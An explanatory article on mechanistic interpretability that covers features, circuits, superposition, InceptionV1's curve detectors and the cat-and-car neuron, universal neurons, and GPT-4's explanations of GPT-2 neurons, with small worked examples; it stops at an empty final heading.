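# Features and Circuits in Mechanistic Interpretability

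## What features and circuits are

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by working out what its internal parts do. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that its behaviour depends on, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Researchers describe what they find mostly in terms of features and circuits. A feature is, roughly, something the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the language of a sentence. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out some computation. *Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, did much to establish both terms, and their meanings have shifted since.

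### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights (one per connection), adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function to produce its activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations depend on the network's input.

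Take an invented network that looks at two pixels, with brightness $L$ on the left and $R$ on the right. Its first layer has three neurons:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(L - R), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(R - L), \quad a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(L + R - 1)$$

The neuron $a_1$ fires when the left pixel is brighter, $a_2$ when the right one is, and $a_3$ when the two together are bright enough. A second layer builds on these:

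$$b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a_1 + 2a_2 - a_3), \quad b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-a_1 - a_2 + 2a_3)$$

For $L = 0.9$ and $R = 0.3$, the first layer outputs 0.6, 0 and 0.2. Then $b_1$ is $1.2 - 0.2 = 1.0$. The sum for $b_2$ is $-0.6 + 0.4 = -0.2$, which the ReLU turns into 0. The list $(0.6, 0, 0.2)$ is the first layer's activation vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron.

A direction in that space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron in a layer, and its value is the weighted sum of their activations. The direction $(1, 0, 0)$ gives $a_1$, so every neuron is also a direction. The direction $(1, 1, 0)$ adds $a_1$ and $a_2$ and ignores $a_3$, which gives $|L - R|$, the contrast between the pixels regardless of which side is brighter. No single neuron in the first layer carries that quantity, but the layer as a whole does, and this is the basic reason for looking at directions.

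### Inside a transformer

Language models use a different layout, the transformer. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next as a running sum. Each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one step of the sum as

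$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which people in the field usually fold into the neighbouring weights.

The attention part contains several heads that work in parallel, and only these heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can attend to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then computes a value vector at each of those positions, mixes the values according to the weights, and writes the mixture into the stream at the current position. The head computes where to attend and what to copy separately, with different parameters,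 so a researcher can study one without the other.

The MLP part processes each position separately. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a plain network like the two-pixel one. This part contains neurons in the sense above, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to predict the next token.

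The final vector is the sum of the outputs of the embedding, attention heads and MLP layers, so a researcher can split it into their separate contributions. Even the embedding alone, passed straight to the unembedding, can capture that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "neuron" only for axes that some operation in the model singles out. An MLP layer has neurons because its nonlinear function acts on each axis separately. The residual stream has none, because one could rotate its axes, and rotate every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore have to look for features in the residual stream as directions, which need not line up with its axes.

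### The three claims of 2020

Olah and Cammarata's group, then at OpenAI, worked on images. Their main subject was InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with around 10,000 neurons. Distill, the online journal that published the essay, opened a series of short articles on the plan of going through the model neuron by neuron. The essay supplied the case for bothering, in three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, which are often just individual neurons.
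2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand as rigorously as the features.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The essay calls these claims speculative and compares them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those survive in modern cell theory, and the third turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues intended each of their own claims both as a statement of fact about networks and as advice on how to study them. Refuting the factual claim would not show that the advice is bad, since features might not be fundamental in any deep sense and still be the most useful thing to look for.

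The group supported the first claim with thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. They found most of these neurons understandable, but some respond to several unrelated things, which the group attributed to superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has neurons. They called their evidence for the claim about different models anecdotal, since it consisted of a couple of simple visual features that also appeared in networks such as AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. If that claim were false, they thought the research could continue, but it would be limited to a handful of important models, and little learned from one would apply to the next.

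The essay's glossary defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning anything that assigns one number to each input. Every neuron fits this definition, as does any arbitrary mixture of neurons. A separate entry defines a "meaningful feature" more narrowly, as one that genuinely responds to a property a person can put into words.

The same glossary defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network. Its nodes are neurons or directions, and its edges connect nodes in adjacent layers. If both nodes are neurons, the edge's weight is the ordinary weight between them. In an image network like InceptionV1, which applies the same weights across the whole image, this is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. If the nodes are directions $n_1$ and $n_2$, the edge's weight is $n_1 W n_2^T$, where $W$ is the matrix of weights between the layers and $T$ denotes the transpose,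 which here turns a row of numbers into a column.

In the two-pixel network $W$ has a row for each first-layer neuron and a column for each second-layer neuron. Let $n_1 = (1, 1, 0)$, the contrast direction, and $n_2 = (1, -1)$, which reads $b_1$ minus $b_2$. Then

$$n_1 W n_2^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = 6$$

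The result is positive, so contrast in the first layer excites this direction in the second; a negative result would mean inhibition. With $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, the same formula gives 2, the weight from $a_1$ to $b_1$. The result depends on the lengths of the two vectors (scaling the original vectors to length 1 gives 3), and the formula ignores the ReLU. On the input above, raising $a_1$ and $a_2$ by 0.1 each would raise $b_1 - b_2$ by 0.6 without the ReLU, but the actual increase is 0.4 because $b_2$ is already at zero and cannot fall further.

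The rule about adjacent layers does not apply to transformers, where any layer can read what any earlier layer wrote to the residual stream. In their 2021 framework, Elhage and colleagues use an equivalent called virtual weights, the product of the matrix with which one layer writes to the stream and the matrix with which a later layer reads from it. Later work defines circuits much more loosely. For Barez and colleagues, the nodes may be features or whole components, such as attention heads or MLP layers, and an edge is any flow of information between them. They also distinguish circuits that should reproduce a capability over a whole dataset of prompts from circuits that describe how the model handled a single prompt. A circuit that accounts for one prompt may explain little about how the model handles another.

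### What "feature" has come to mean

The meaning of "feature" has changed more than that of "circuit". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four meanings of the word. In some early work, a feature is an individual neuron. It can also be a linear direction along which some property of interest varies, which is how the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines it. They say the dominant use today is an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explicitly adopts this sense. In work on circuits, a feature can simply be a node in the graph.

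These definitions give different counts of the features in the first layer of the two-pixel network. There are three if features are neurons and infinitely many if any direction counts, while if features are dictionary entries, the number depends partly on how large a dictionary the experimenter chose to train. Joshi and colleagues think the ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis, and that seems right. They define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace, and leave it to experiments to determine whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure, possibly a curved one, that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on behaviour related to it.

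All of these meanings refer to something inside the model. People also use "feature" for the thing outside it that the model responds to, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) borrows two terms from the philosophy of mind to distinguish these uses. The vehicle is the internal unit that carries the information, and the content is what it represents. In the two-pixel network, the direction $(1, 1, 0)$ is the vehicle and the contrast between the pixels is the content. Anyone can check by algebra that these match exactly. In a real network, researchers have to argue that a unit represents a particular content, and they can be wrong. For example, a unit that fires on pictures of cats might represent cats or cat-shaped things.

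"A scalar function of the input" blurs this line, since a neuron's activation and the contrast are both functions of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues tried to define the content side but didn't find a definition that satisfied them. If any function of the input counts, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat". If only properties that humans understand count, the definition excludes anything a model discovers before we do, such as an unknown chemical structure that helps predict how proteins fold. They loosely settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. The definition is also awkward to apply, because it depends on a network that in most cases nobody has trained.

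### Weights, activations and ablation

A researcher with full access to a network can read its weights and record its activations, and the two support different conclusions. A weight is the same for every input, but a researcher can interpret it only after understanding the units it connects. Its size also does not show how often it has an effect. For example, the weight of 2 from $a_2$ to $b_1$ contributes nothing on the input above because $a_2$ is zero there.

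Activations show what happens inside a network on actual inputs, but by themselves they yield only correlations. A popular way to study them is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a layer's activations. Joshi and colleagues cite two findings as reasons for caution. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that probes can fit randomly assigned labels, and Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that how easily a probe extracts a property does not correlate with how much the model's task depends on it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but one has to intervene on the network to test whether it uses that information.

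Ablation is the simplest way to interfere. The experimenter replaces a component's activation with a fixed value, runs the rest of the network as usual, and compares the outputs. Setting $a_1$ to zero on the input above lowers $b_1$ from 1.0 to 0 and raises $b_2$ from 0 to 0.4, so $a_1$ was increasing $b_1$ and suppressing $b_2$. Zero may be an unusual value for a component, so people often substitute its average over many inputs instead. If that average were 0.2, $b_1$ and $b_2$ would both be 0.2, a much milder effect. (A refinement, activation patching, substitutes the activation recorded on a different input.) The result also depends on the input. If the two pixels are swapped, so that $L = 0.3$ and $R = 0.9$, $a_1$ is already zero and setting it to zero changes nothing. An experimenter who tested only such inputs would wrongly conclude that the neuron does nothing.

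An ablation result therefore depends on the component, the replacement value and the inputs. Joshi and colleagues argue that such a result supports only a claim about the effect of that intervention on the prompts tested, not a claim that the behaviour happens only in that component. Barez and colleagues give an example from language models. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards or away from refusing a request. This does not show that the direction is the model's whole representation of refusal, because other, undiscovered structures may have the same effect.

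## Curve detectors: a circuit read from the weights

Four consecutive layers of InceptionV1 contain neurons that respond to curves. The best studied are the ten in mixed3b, an early layer and the third of the four. They are the simplest case of features and circuits, because each feature is a single neuron and the circuit consists of ordinary weights between neurons. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) write in *Curve Detectors* that they expected to understand the ten neurons within a week but spent months on them.

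They chose curves partly to persuade sceptics. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons in image networks respond to properties that a person could name. Most accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, but many doubted claims about ear or face detectors, and some thought that networks respond to little besides texture. A curve detector is only slightly more complex than an edge detector. Curves are also easy to draw, and mixed3b is close enough to the input that one can follow every connection back to the pixels. Training did not directly reward InceptionV1 for detecting curves, only for classifying whole images.

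### What the claim amounts to

Each neuron fires most strongly for curves at one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, and its activation falls as the curve rotates away from that orientation. It responds to a wide range of radii, and brightness, texture and colour make little difference. The neurons fire a little more, though, when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, and when short lines stick out from it at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues list several explanations for the comb effect, including the spokes of wheels and a side effect of how earlier layers build lines, but favour none.

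Calling such a neuron a curve detector involves several claims. The curve itself has to make the neuron fire, not something that tends to appear alongside curves. The neuron has to respond to many kinds of curves, and it should have no second, unrelated function. The ten neurons together should also cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments, four about when the neurons fire and three about the weights, and no single argument establishes all these claims.

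### When the neurons fire

Feature visualisation adjusts an image step by step to make a neuron fire more strongly. For curve detectors, the result is always a curve, even when the optimisation also rewards variety among the images. Everything in the image is there because it raised the activation, so something that merely correlates with curves cannot explain the result. But the method only shows what makes a neuron fire most strongly, and a neuron that fires strongly for curves could still fire weakly for something else.

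Dataset examples, photographs that activate the neuron to different degrees, show how it responds across the rest of its range. Cammarata and colleagues did this work mostly on one neuron, 3b:379. The weighted sum going into its ReLU averages about −200, so it fires in only 11% of cases. Clear curves in the right orientation activate it most strongly, and curves that are too flat or slightly turned activate it more weakly. The sum tends to be near zero for straight lines and is most negative for curves more than 45 degrees off.

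Photographs raise the problem of correlation again, because many of the images that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks. To find out which part of an image mattered, the team multiplied each earlier neuron's activation by its weight to 3b:379 and visualised the resulting combination. For the clocks and other images with high activations, this showed curves. Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. High activations matched the curve labels well.

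Strong activations are so rare, however, that most images with curves activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The team therefore measured how much each activation level contributes to the neuron's average output. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 cases adds 0.5 to the average, as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in 10. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

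The other 45% comes from images with other labels, which the team attributes to labelling mistakes and noise. When they traced the activation back to the previous layer, they found faint curves in many of these images, and they call the neuron a superhuman curve detector in such cases. They may be right, but they are using the neuron's own inputs to overrule the human label, and the labels come from one person looking at one neuron. The 55% figure seems to me the weakest part of the case that the neuron has no second function.

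To avoid the clutter of photographs, the team drew curves at many orientations and radii. The best of them drove activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average, and changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. The team also drew angles, to check whether any shape with roughly the right orientation would do. Angles excited the neurons when one arm lined up with part of the preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. This is good evidence that roundness matters, though it is impossible to test every shape. The drawings also showed that the responses are fragile, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature can shift the activation by several standard deviations.

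To test joint tuning, the team rotated photographs that activate one of the neurons. As that neuron's activation fell, the activation of the next one in the family rose. This supports the claim that the ten neurons detect rotated copies of the same feature, but rotating a photograph rotates everything in it, so the test cannot show that this feature is a curve. Olah and colleagues describe the family as covering the full 360 degrees, but the more detailed plots in *Curve Detectors* have two large gaps and some smaller ones. Other neurons in the layer, which respond to curves in two different orientations, partly fill these gaps.

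### Reading the weights

The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors, which also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way. These and some line detectors supply most of the input to the ten neurons. Each of the ten takes input from a 5×5 grid of neighbouring positions, so every earlier neuron connects to it through 25 weights, one per position.

Take an early detector and a later one that share an orientation, say the top of a circle. An invented grid with the same general pattern as the real ones would be

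$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 3 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & -1 & -1 & -1 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The large positive weights form an arch. If the early detector fires with activation 1 at each of the arch's five positions, it contributes $2 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 11$ to the later neuron's sum. If it fires along the middle row instead, it contributes $2 - 1 - 1 - 1 + 2 = 1$. The later neuron thus responds when small pieces of curve lie along a larger curve.

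Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arch, so a curve facing the wrong way lowers the sum. When an early detector is slightly out of line with the later one, its positive weights are often stronger at the end of the arch where the two align best. The next neuron in the family has the same pattern of weights, rotated to match its orientation. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit. It greatly reduces the work of analysis, because someone who understands one member of the family mostly understands the others.

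This account of the implementation helps answer whether the neuron also fires for some reason the tests missed, which no collection of images can settle. The team found no sign of another cause in the large weights, but they also found many small weights whose role they do not understand. Each may be negligible, but together they could add up on some inputs, so the weights make a second function less likely without ruling it out.

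The weights themselves are also approximate. The two layers are connected through a bottleneck, a smaller set of units with its own ReLU. The published grids show the weights into the bottleneck multiplied by the weights out of it, without that ReLU. Suppose that neurons $p$ and $q$ feed a bottleneck unit with weights 1 and −1, and that the unit feeds a curve detector with weight 2. Multiplied out, $q$ has a weight of −2. If $p = 0$ and $q = 1$, the grid gives a contribution of −2, but the ReLU turns the unit's −1 into 0, so the true contribution is 0. In this example, $q$ can only cancel the effect of $p$. The grids can therefore be wrong about how strongly one neuron inhibits another. The attributions for 3b:379 have the same weakness because they treat its input as a linear function of the previous layer.

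The sixth argument is that later layers use the curve detectors as expected. Neurons there that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors in ways that fit those shapes. If these later neurons are labelled correctly, this shows that the rest of the network uses the detectors' output as information about curves, but the labels rest on similar methods. One neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, looks like a curve detector with puzzling responses at two other angles. In photographs, it seems to respond to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues accept that choosing between such descriptions can be a matter of judgement.

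### A hand-written replacement

The last and most demanding argument is that if the team understood the algorithm, they should be able to write it themselves. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in a set of artificial curve detectors. Nobody trained these weights or copied them from InceptionV1.

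*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that the artificial neurons approximate the originals on drawn curves across a range of radii and orientations. The artificial circuit is large, with around 50,000 parameters. It handles colours and textures less well than the original, which suggests that some of the connections it leaves out matter for photographs.

The match shows that the proposed algorithm can produce this pattern of responses. Different weights can produce similar behaviour, so the match alone would not show that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, but the weight grids provide separate evidence that it does. A match on drawn curves also does not show that InceptionV1 would classify photographs equally well with the replacement installed.

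### Dog heads facing left and right

The same approach works on more complex features. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit across four layers that recognises dog heads. InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that includes over a hundred kinds of dog, and it has many neurons that detect parts of dogs. Over three layers, one pathway detects heads facing left and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Neurons in the final layer take input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

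The position of the parts matters too. A neuron that detects a head with a neck is excited by a head only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Training could have produced a cruder neuron that fires for any jumble of fur, eyes and snout. More direct connections also bypass the two pathways, so the diagram leaves out part of the circuit.

Olah reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks causes the network to misclassify animals that face right, which is the specific failure this circuit predicts. At the time, he estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of the model's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

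### Curve detectors that no single neuron showed

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) explained the gaps in the family by applying sparse autoencoders, which find directions rather than individual neurons, to the same layers. Some of the directions closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations where the 2020 plots had gaps. The network spread its representation of those orientations over several neurons, so a search through individual neurons could not find them.

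Gorton also examined 3b:359, one of the neurons that respond to two orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on activity. The maximum activation of the double detector fell, and the maximum activations of the two single-curve detectors rose. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends on a setting the experimenter chooses.

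InceptionV1 divides mixed3b into parallel branches, and Gorton at first analysed only the branch that contains the curve neurons, assuming that a feature would stay within one branch. A later run on the whole layer contradicted this. Curve detectors were among the features most concentrated in that branch, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight on neurons there. Gorton calls the work a very early report and offers examples, not a systematic survey, but the results still make it hard to treat the ten neurons as the complete family. They do not contradict the 2020 account of how each neuron works, but a full circuit for curves would need nodes that are not neurons.

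### Whether other networks learn the same neurons

Olah and colleagues had seen two features in several image networks, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. Both features also appeared in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Olah and colleagues said that better evidence would require showing that the same features form in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them. A correlation between neurons would not be enough, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector fire on many of the same images.

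Matching neurons between networks is difficult, and some researchers avoid it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compares 162 vision models by dimensions of their embeddings, on the grounds that individual neurons have no canonical counterpart in another model.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did match individual neurons, using language models that differed only in the random seed for their training. For each neuron $i$ in one model, $a$, they computed the correlation $\rho$ between its activations and those of every neuron $j$ in another model, $m$, over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest. They then repeated this after randomly rotating the other model's layers, which replaces its neurons with arbitrary mixtures. The neuron's score is the difference, averaged over the set $M$ of four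 other models:

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{a,m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{a,m} \right)$$

Here $\bar{\rho}$ is the correlation after rotation. If a neuron's best match averages 0.8 before rotation and 0.2 after, its score is 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if it scored above 0.5, though they noted that they had no principled reason for choosing that cut-off. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this threshold, a little over 1%. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family.

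These figures are low for models with the same architecture and training data, the conditions most favourable to a match. They do not refute the 2020 claim, which allowed features to be directions, because two networks could represent the same property with different mixtures of neurons and this score would miss it. The neurons that passed were unusually easy to interpret and tended to fire rarely but strongly, for example on medical text or just after a comma. But the test relies on correlation, so the objection about fur and dogs also applies to it.

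The drop in score from GPT2-small to GPT2-medium may come partly from how the score is calculated. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the score would fall if the best match after rotation grew faster with model size than the best match between real neurons. Using the same baseline for both sizes would separate this effect from a true difference.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, used a similar score, computed over 5 million tokens, to follow five GPT-2 Small models through training. The share of neurons that counted as universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons that qualified at one checkpoint still did at the next. The share depends far more on the cut-off score than on training time. At 300,000 steps, it is 11.33% with a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.41% with a cut-off of 0.6.

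They also set the universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. They report that setting all the other neurons to zero changed the predictions very little. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of GPT-2 Small's MLP neurons hardly affect its predictions, which is surprising enough to call for replication. Universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect, so the result may have more to do with that layer than with universality.

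## The cat-and-car neuron: one neuron with several meanings

Each curve detector appears to stand for one thing, which made its circuit comparatively easy to read. Neuron 55 of the layer mixed4e (4e:55), deeper in InceptionV1, looks much messier. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are usually called polysemantic. 4e:55 became the standard example, and much of the field took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the 2020 essay, argued that he and everyone else had misread it.

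### Why the neuron was a problem

Olah and colleagues rejected the possibility that the neuron responds to a subtle property shared by cats and cars. Feature visualisation produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and they saw no such property common to all of these.

Such neurons undermine the method that worked for curves, where a researcher who knew what two neurons detected could interpret the weight between them. If each neuron has five meanings, one weight connects 25 pairs of meanings. Suppose that 4e:55 excites a later neuron that responds to trucks and to fur. The weight might be positive because a car front is evidence of a truck, or because a cat's face is evidence of fur. Either way, the same weight also links car fronts to fur and cat faces to trucks. A researcher cannot tell from the weight alone which of these links helped the network during training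 and which are accidents.

Another circuit in InceptionV1 suggests that this mixing has a purpose. In mixed4c, two layers before 4e:55, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no comparable car detector. The car signal spreads over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixing can't come from an inability to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

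An invented example shows how. Four neurons, $d_1$ to $d_4$, each detect one breed of dog, and a car adds 0.5 to all four. Two units in the next layer read them:

$$\text{car} = \mathrm{ReLU}(d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 - 1), \quad \text{breed}_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(d_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(d_2 + d_3 + d_4)\right)$$

A car on its own gives 1 for the car unit and 0 for the breed unit. A dog of the first breed, with $d_1 = 1$, gives 0 for the car unit and 1 for the breed unit. Four neurons can therefore represent five things unambiguously when only one is present. But if a photograph shows dogs of the first two breeds, the sum is 2, the car unit wrongly indicates a car, and the breed unit drops to 0.67.

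### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to inspect completely. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses the list into $m$ numbers, fewer than $n$, and the same matrix transposed expands it again:

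$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and the constants $b$ to make the output $x'$ resemble the input, by minimising $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores that feature. Two features interfere unless their directions are at right angles.

If the features are almost always present, the trained network gives each of the $m$ most important ones its own dimension and drops the rest. If they are rare enough, it stores more than $m$ features in overlapping directions. The change can be abrupt, and Elhage and colleagues compare it to a phase change.

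Two features and one dimension are enough to see why rarity matters. Let each feature be present with probability $p = 1 - S$. The network could dedicate the dimension to the first feature and always output the average for the second, $p/2$, which gives an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$. Or it could store the features in opposite directions, with $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$. The stored number is then $x_1 - x_2$ and the outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. These are exactly right unless both features are present, which happens with probability $p^2$, and the expected error comes to $p^2/3$. Sharing is better whenever $p$ is below $4/7$, or about 0.57. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, there is less to gain from storing it, and sharing pays only when $p$ is below 0.16. (The calculation compares only these two arrangements,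 and a trained network might find a third.)

With two dimensions and five equally important, rare features, the directions can form a regular pentagon, each 72 degrees from its neighbours. If the vectors have length 1, each entry of $W^T W$ is the cosine of the angle between two features, so it is 1 for a feature with itself, 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for features 144 degrees apart. A bias of −0.309 on every output exactly cancels the interference between neighbours. With the features numbered around the pentagon, the outputs are as follows.

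| Features present, each with value 1 | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (72 degrees apart) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (144 degrees apart) | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature is reconstructed at $1 - 0.309 = 0.69$ of its true value, with no false activity elsewhere. A trained network can correct the shortfall by using vectors about 1.2 times as long and a correspondingly larger bias. The last row shows a more serious failure, which occurs when features 1 and 3 are both active. Each gets a sum of $1 - 0.809 - 0.309 = -0.118$, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets $0.309 + 0.309 - 0.309 = 0.309$ although it is absent. This error adds little to the training loss because rare features are seldom active together.

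In the middle row, by contrast, neighbours add to each other, and the network recovers the pair better than it recovers either feature alone. The network would therefore benefit from placing features next to each other if they often occur together, and 144 degrees apart if they never do. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features, where interference is simply an error to minimise. Concepts in photographs and text are correlated, so the way a real network groups features in superposition need not be arbitrary, which complicates the argument over 4e:55.

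### Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity

Polysemanticity is an observation about what neurons respond to, and superposition is a hypothesis about why, though people often use the two words interchangeably. The observation is much older than the hypothesis. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, neuroscientists were discussing polysemantic neurons in the brain by the 1960s, and Geoffrey Hinton was discussing what might cause them in artificial networks by the early 1980s.

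Superposition in a layer implies that some of its neurons are polysemantic, because the layer represents more features than it has neurons. In the pentagon, for example, if feature 1 lies along the horizontal axis, the five features have horizontal coordinates of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so a neuron on that axis would respond to all five.

A polysemantic neuron such as 4e:55 doesn't establish superposition by itself. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. The simplest is a rotation, in which two neurons store two features along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Both neurons respond to both features and so look polysemantic, but there is one dimension per feature, and the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. A network might also represent features nonlinearly, for instance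 with a low activation for one thing and a high activation for another. Or it might combine parts in a way that doesn't correspond to separate features.

Superposition can also occur where there are no neurons to be polysemantic, as in the residual stream of a transformer.

### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

The evidence from InceptionV1 consisted of a few neurons that people had studied closely. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons, far too many for people to study that way. In 2023 a team at OpenAI that included Cammarata used GPT-4 instead. For each neuron, GPT-4 read passages of text along with the neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation, such as "words related to cooking". To test the explanation, the team gave GPT-4 only that phrase and some other text, and had it predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. The score was essentially the correlation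 between the predictions and the real activations.

Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had an explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. Half of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7, since $0.7^2 = 0.49$.

This figure measures several things at once, although people tended to read it as the share of neurons that make sense. A neuron with a clear meaning fails if GPT-4 describes it too crudely, say by writing "cooking" for a neuron that fires only on verbs of cooking. It also fails if the description is right but GPT-4 guesses badly how strongly the neuron fires. And a neuron can pass with up to half of its variance unexplained, so it could still have a second meaning that the description misses.

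Far more neurons count as interpretable under a looser criterion. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of research on a modified kind of neuron, reports that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of ordinary MLP neurons and 60% of the modified ones. The models were not the same as OpenAI's, but the gap between 1.7% and 35% must be largely due to the criteria, since seeing what a neuron is about is easier than predicting its activation on every token. According to the summary, the modification may also hide some features while making others easier to see, so a higher share of readable neurons doesn't necessarily mean a more readable network.

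### The V-shape reading

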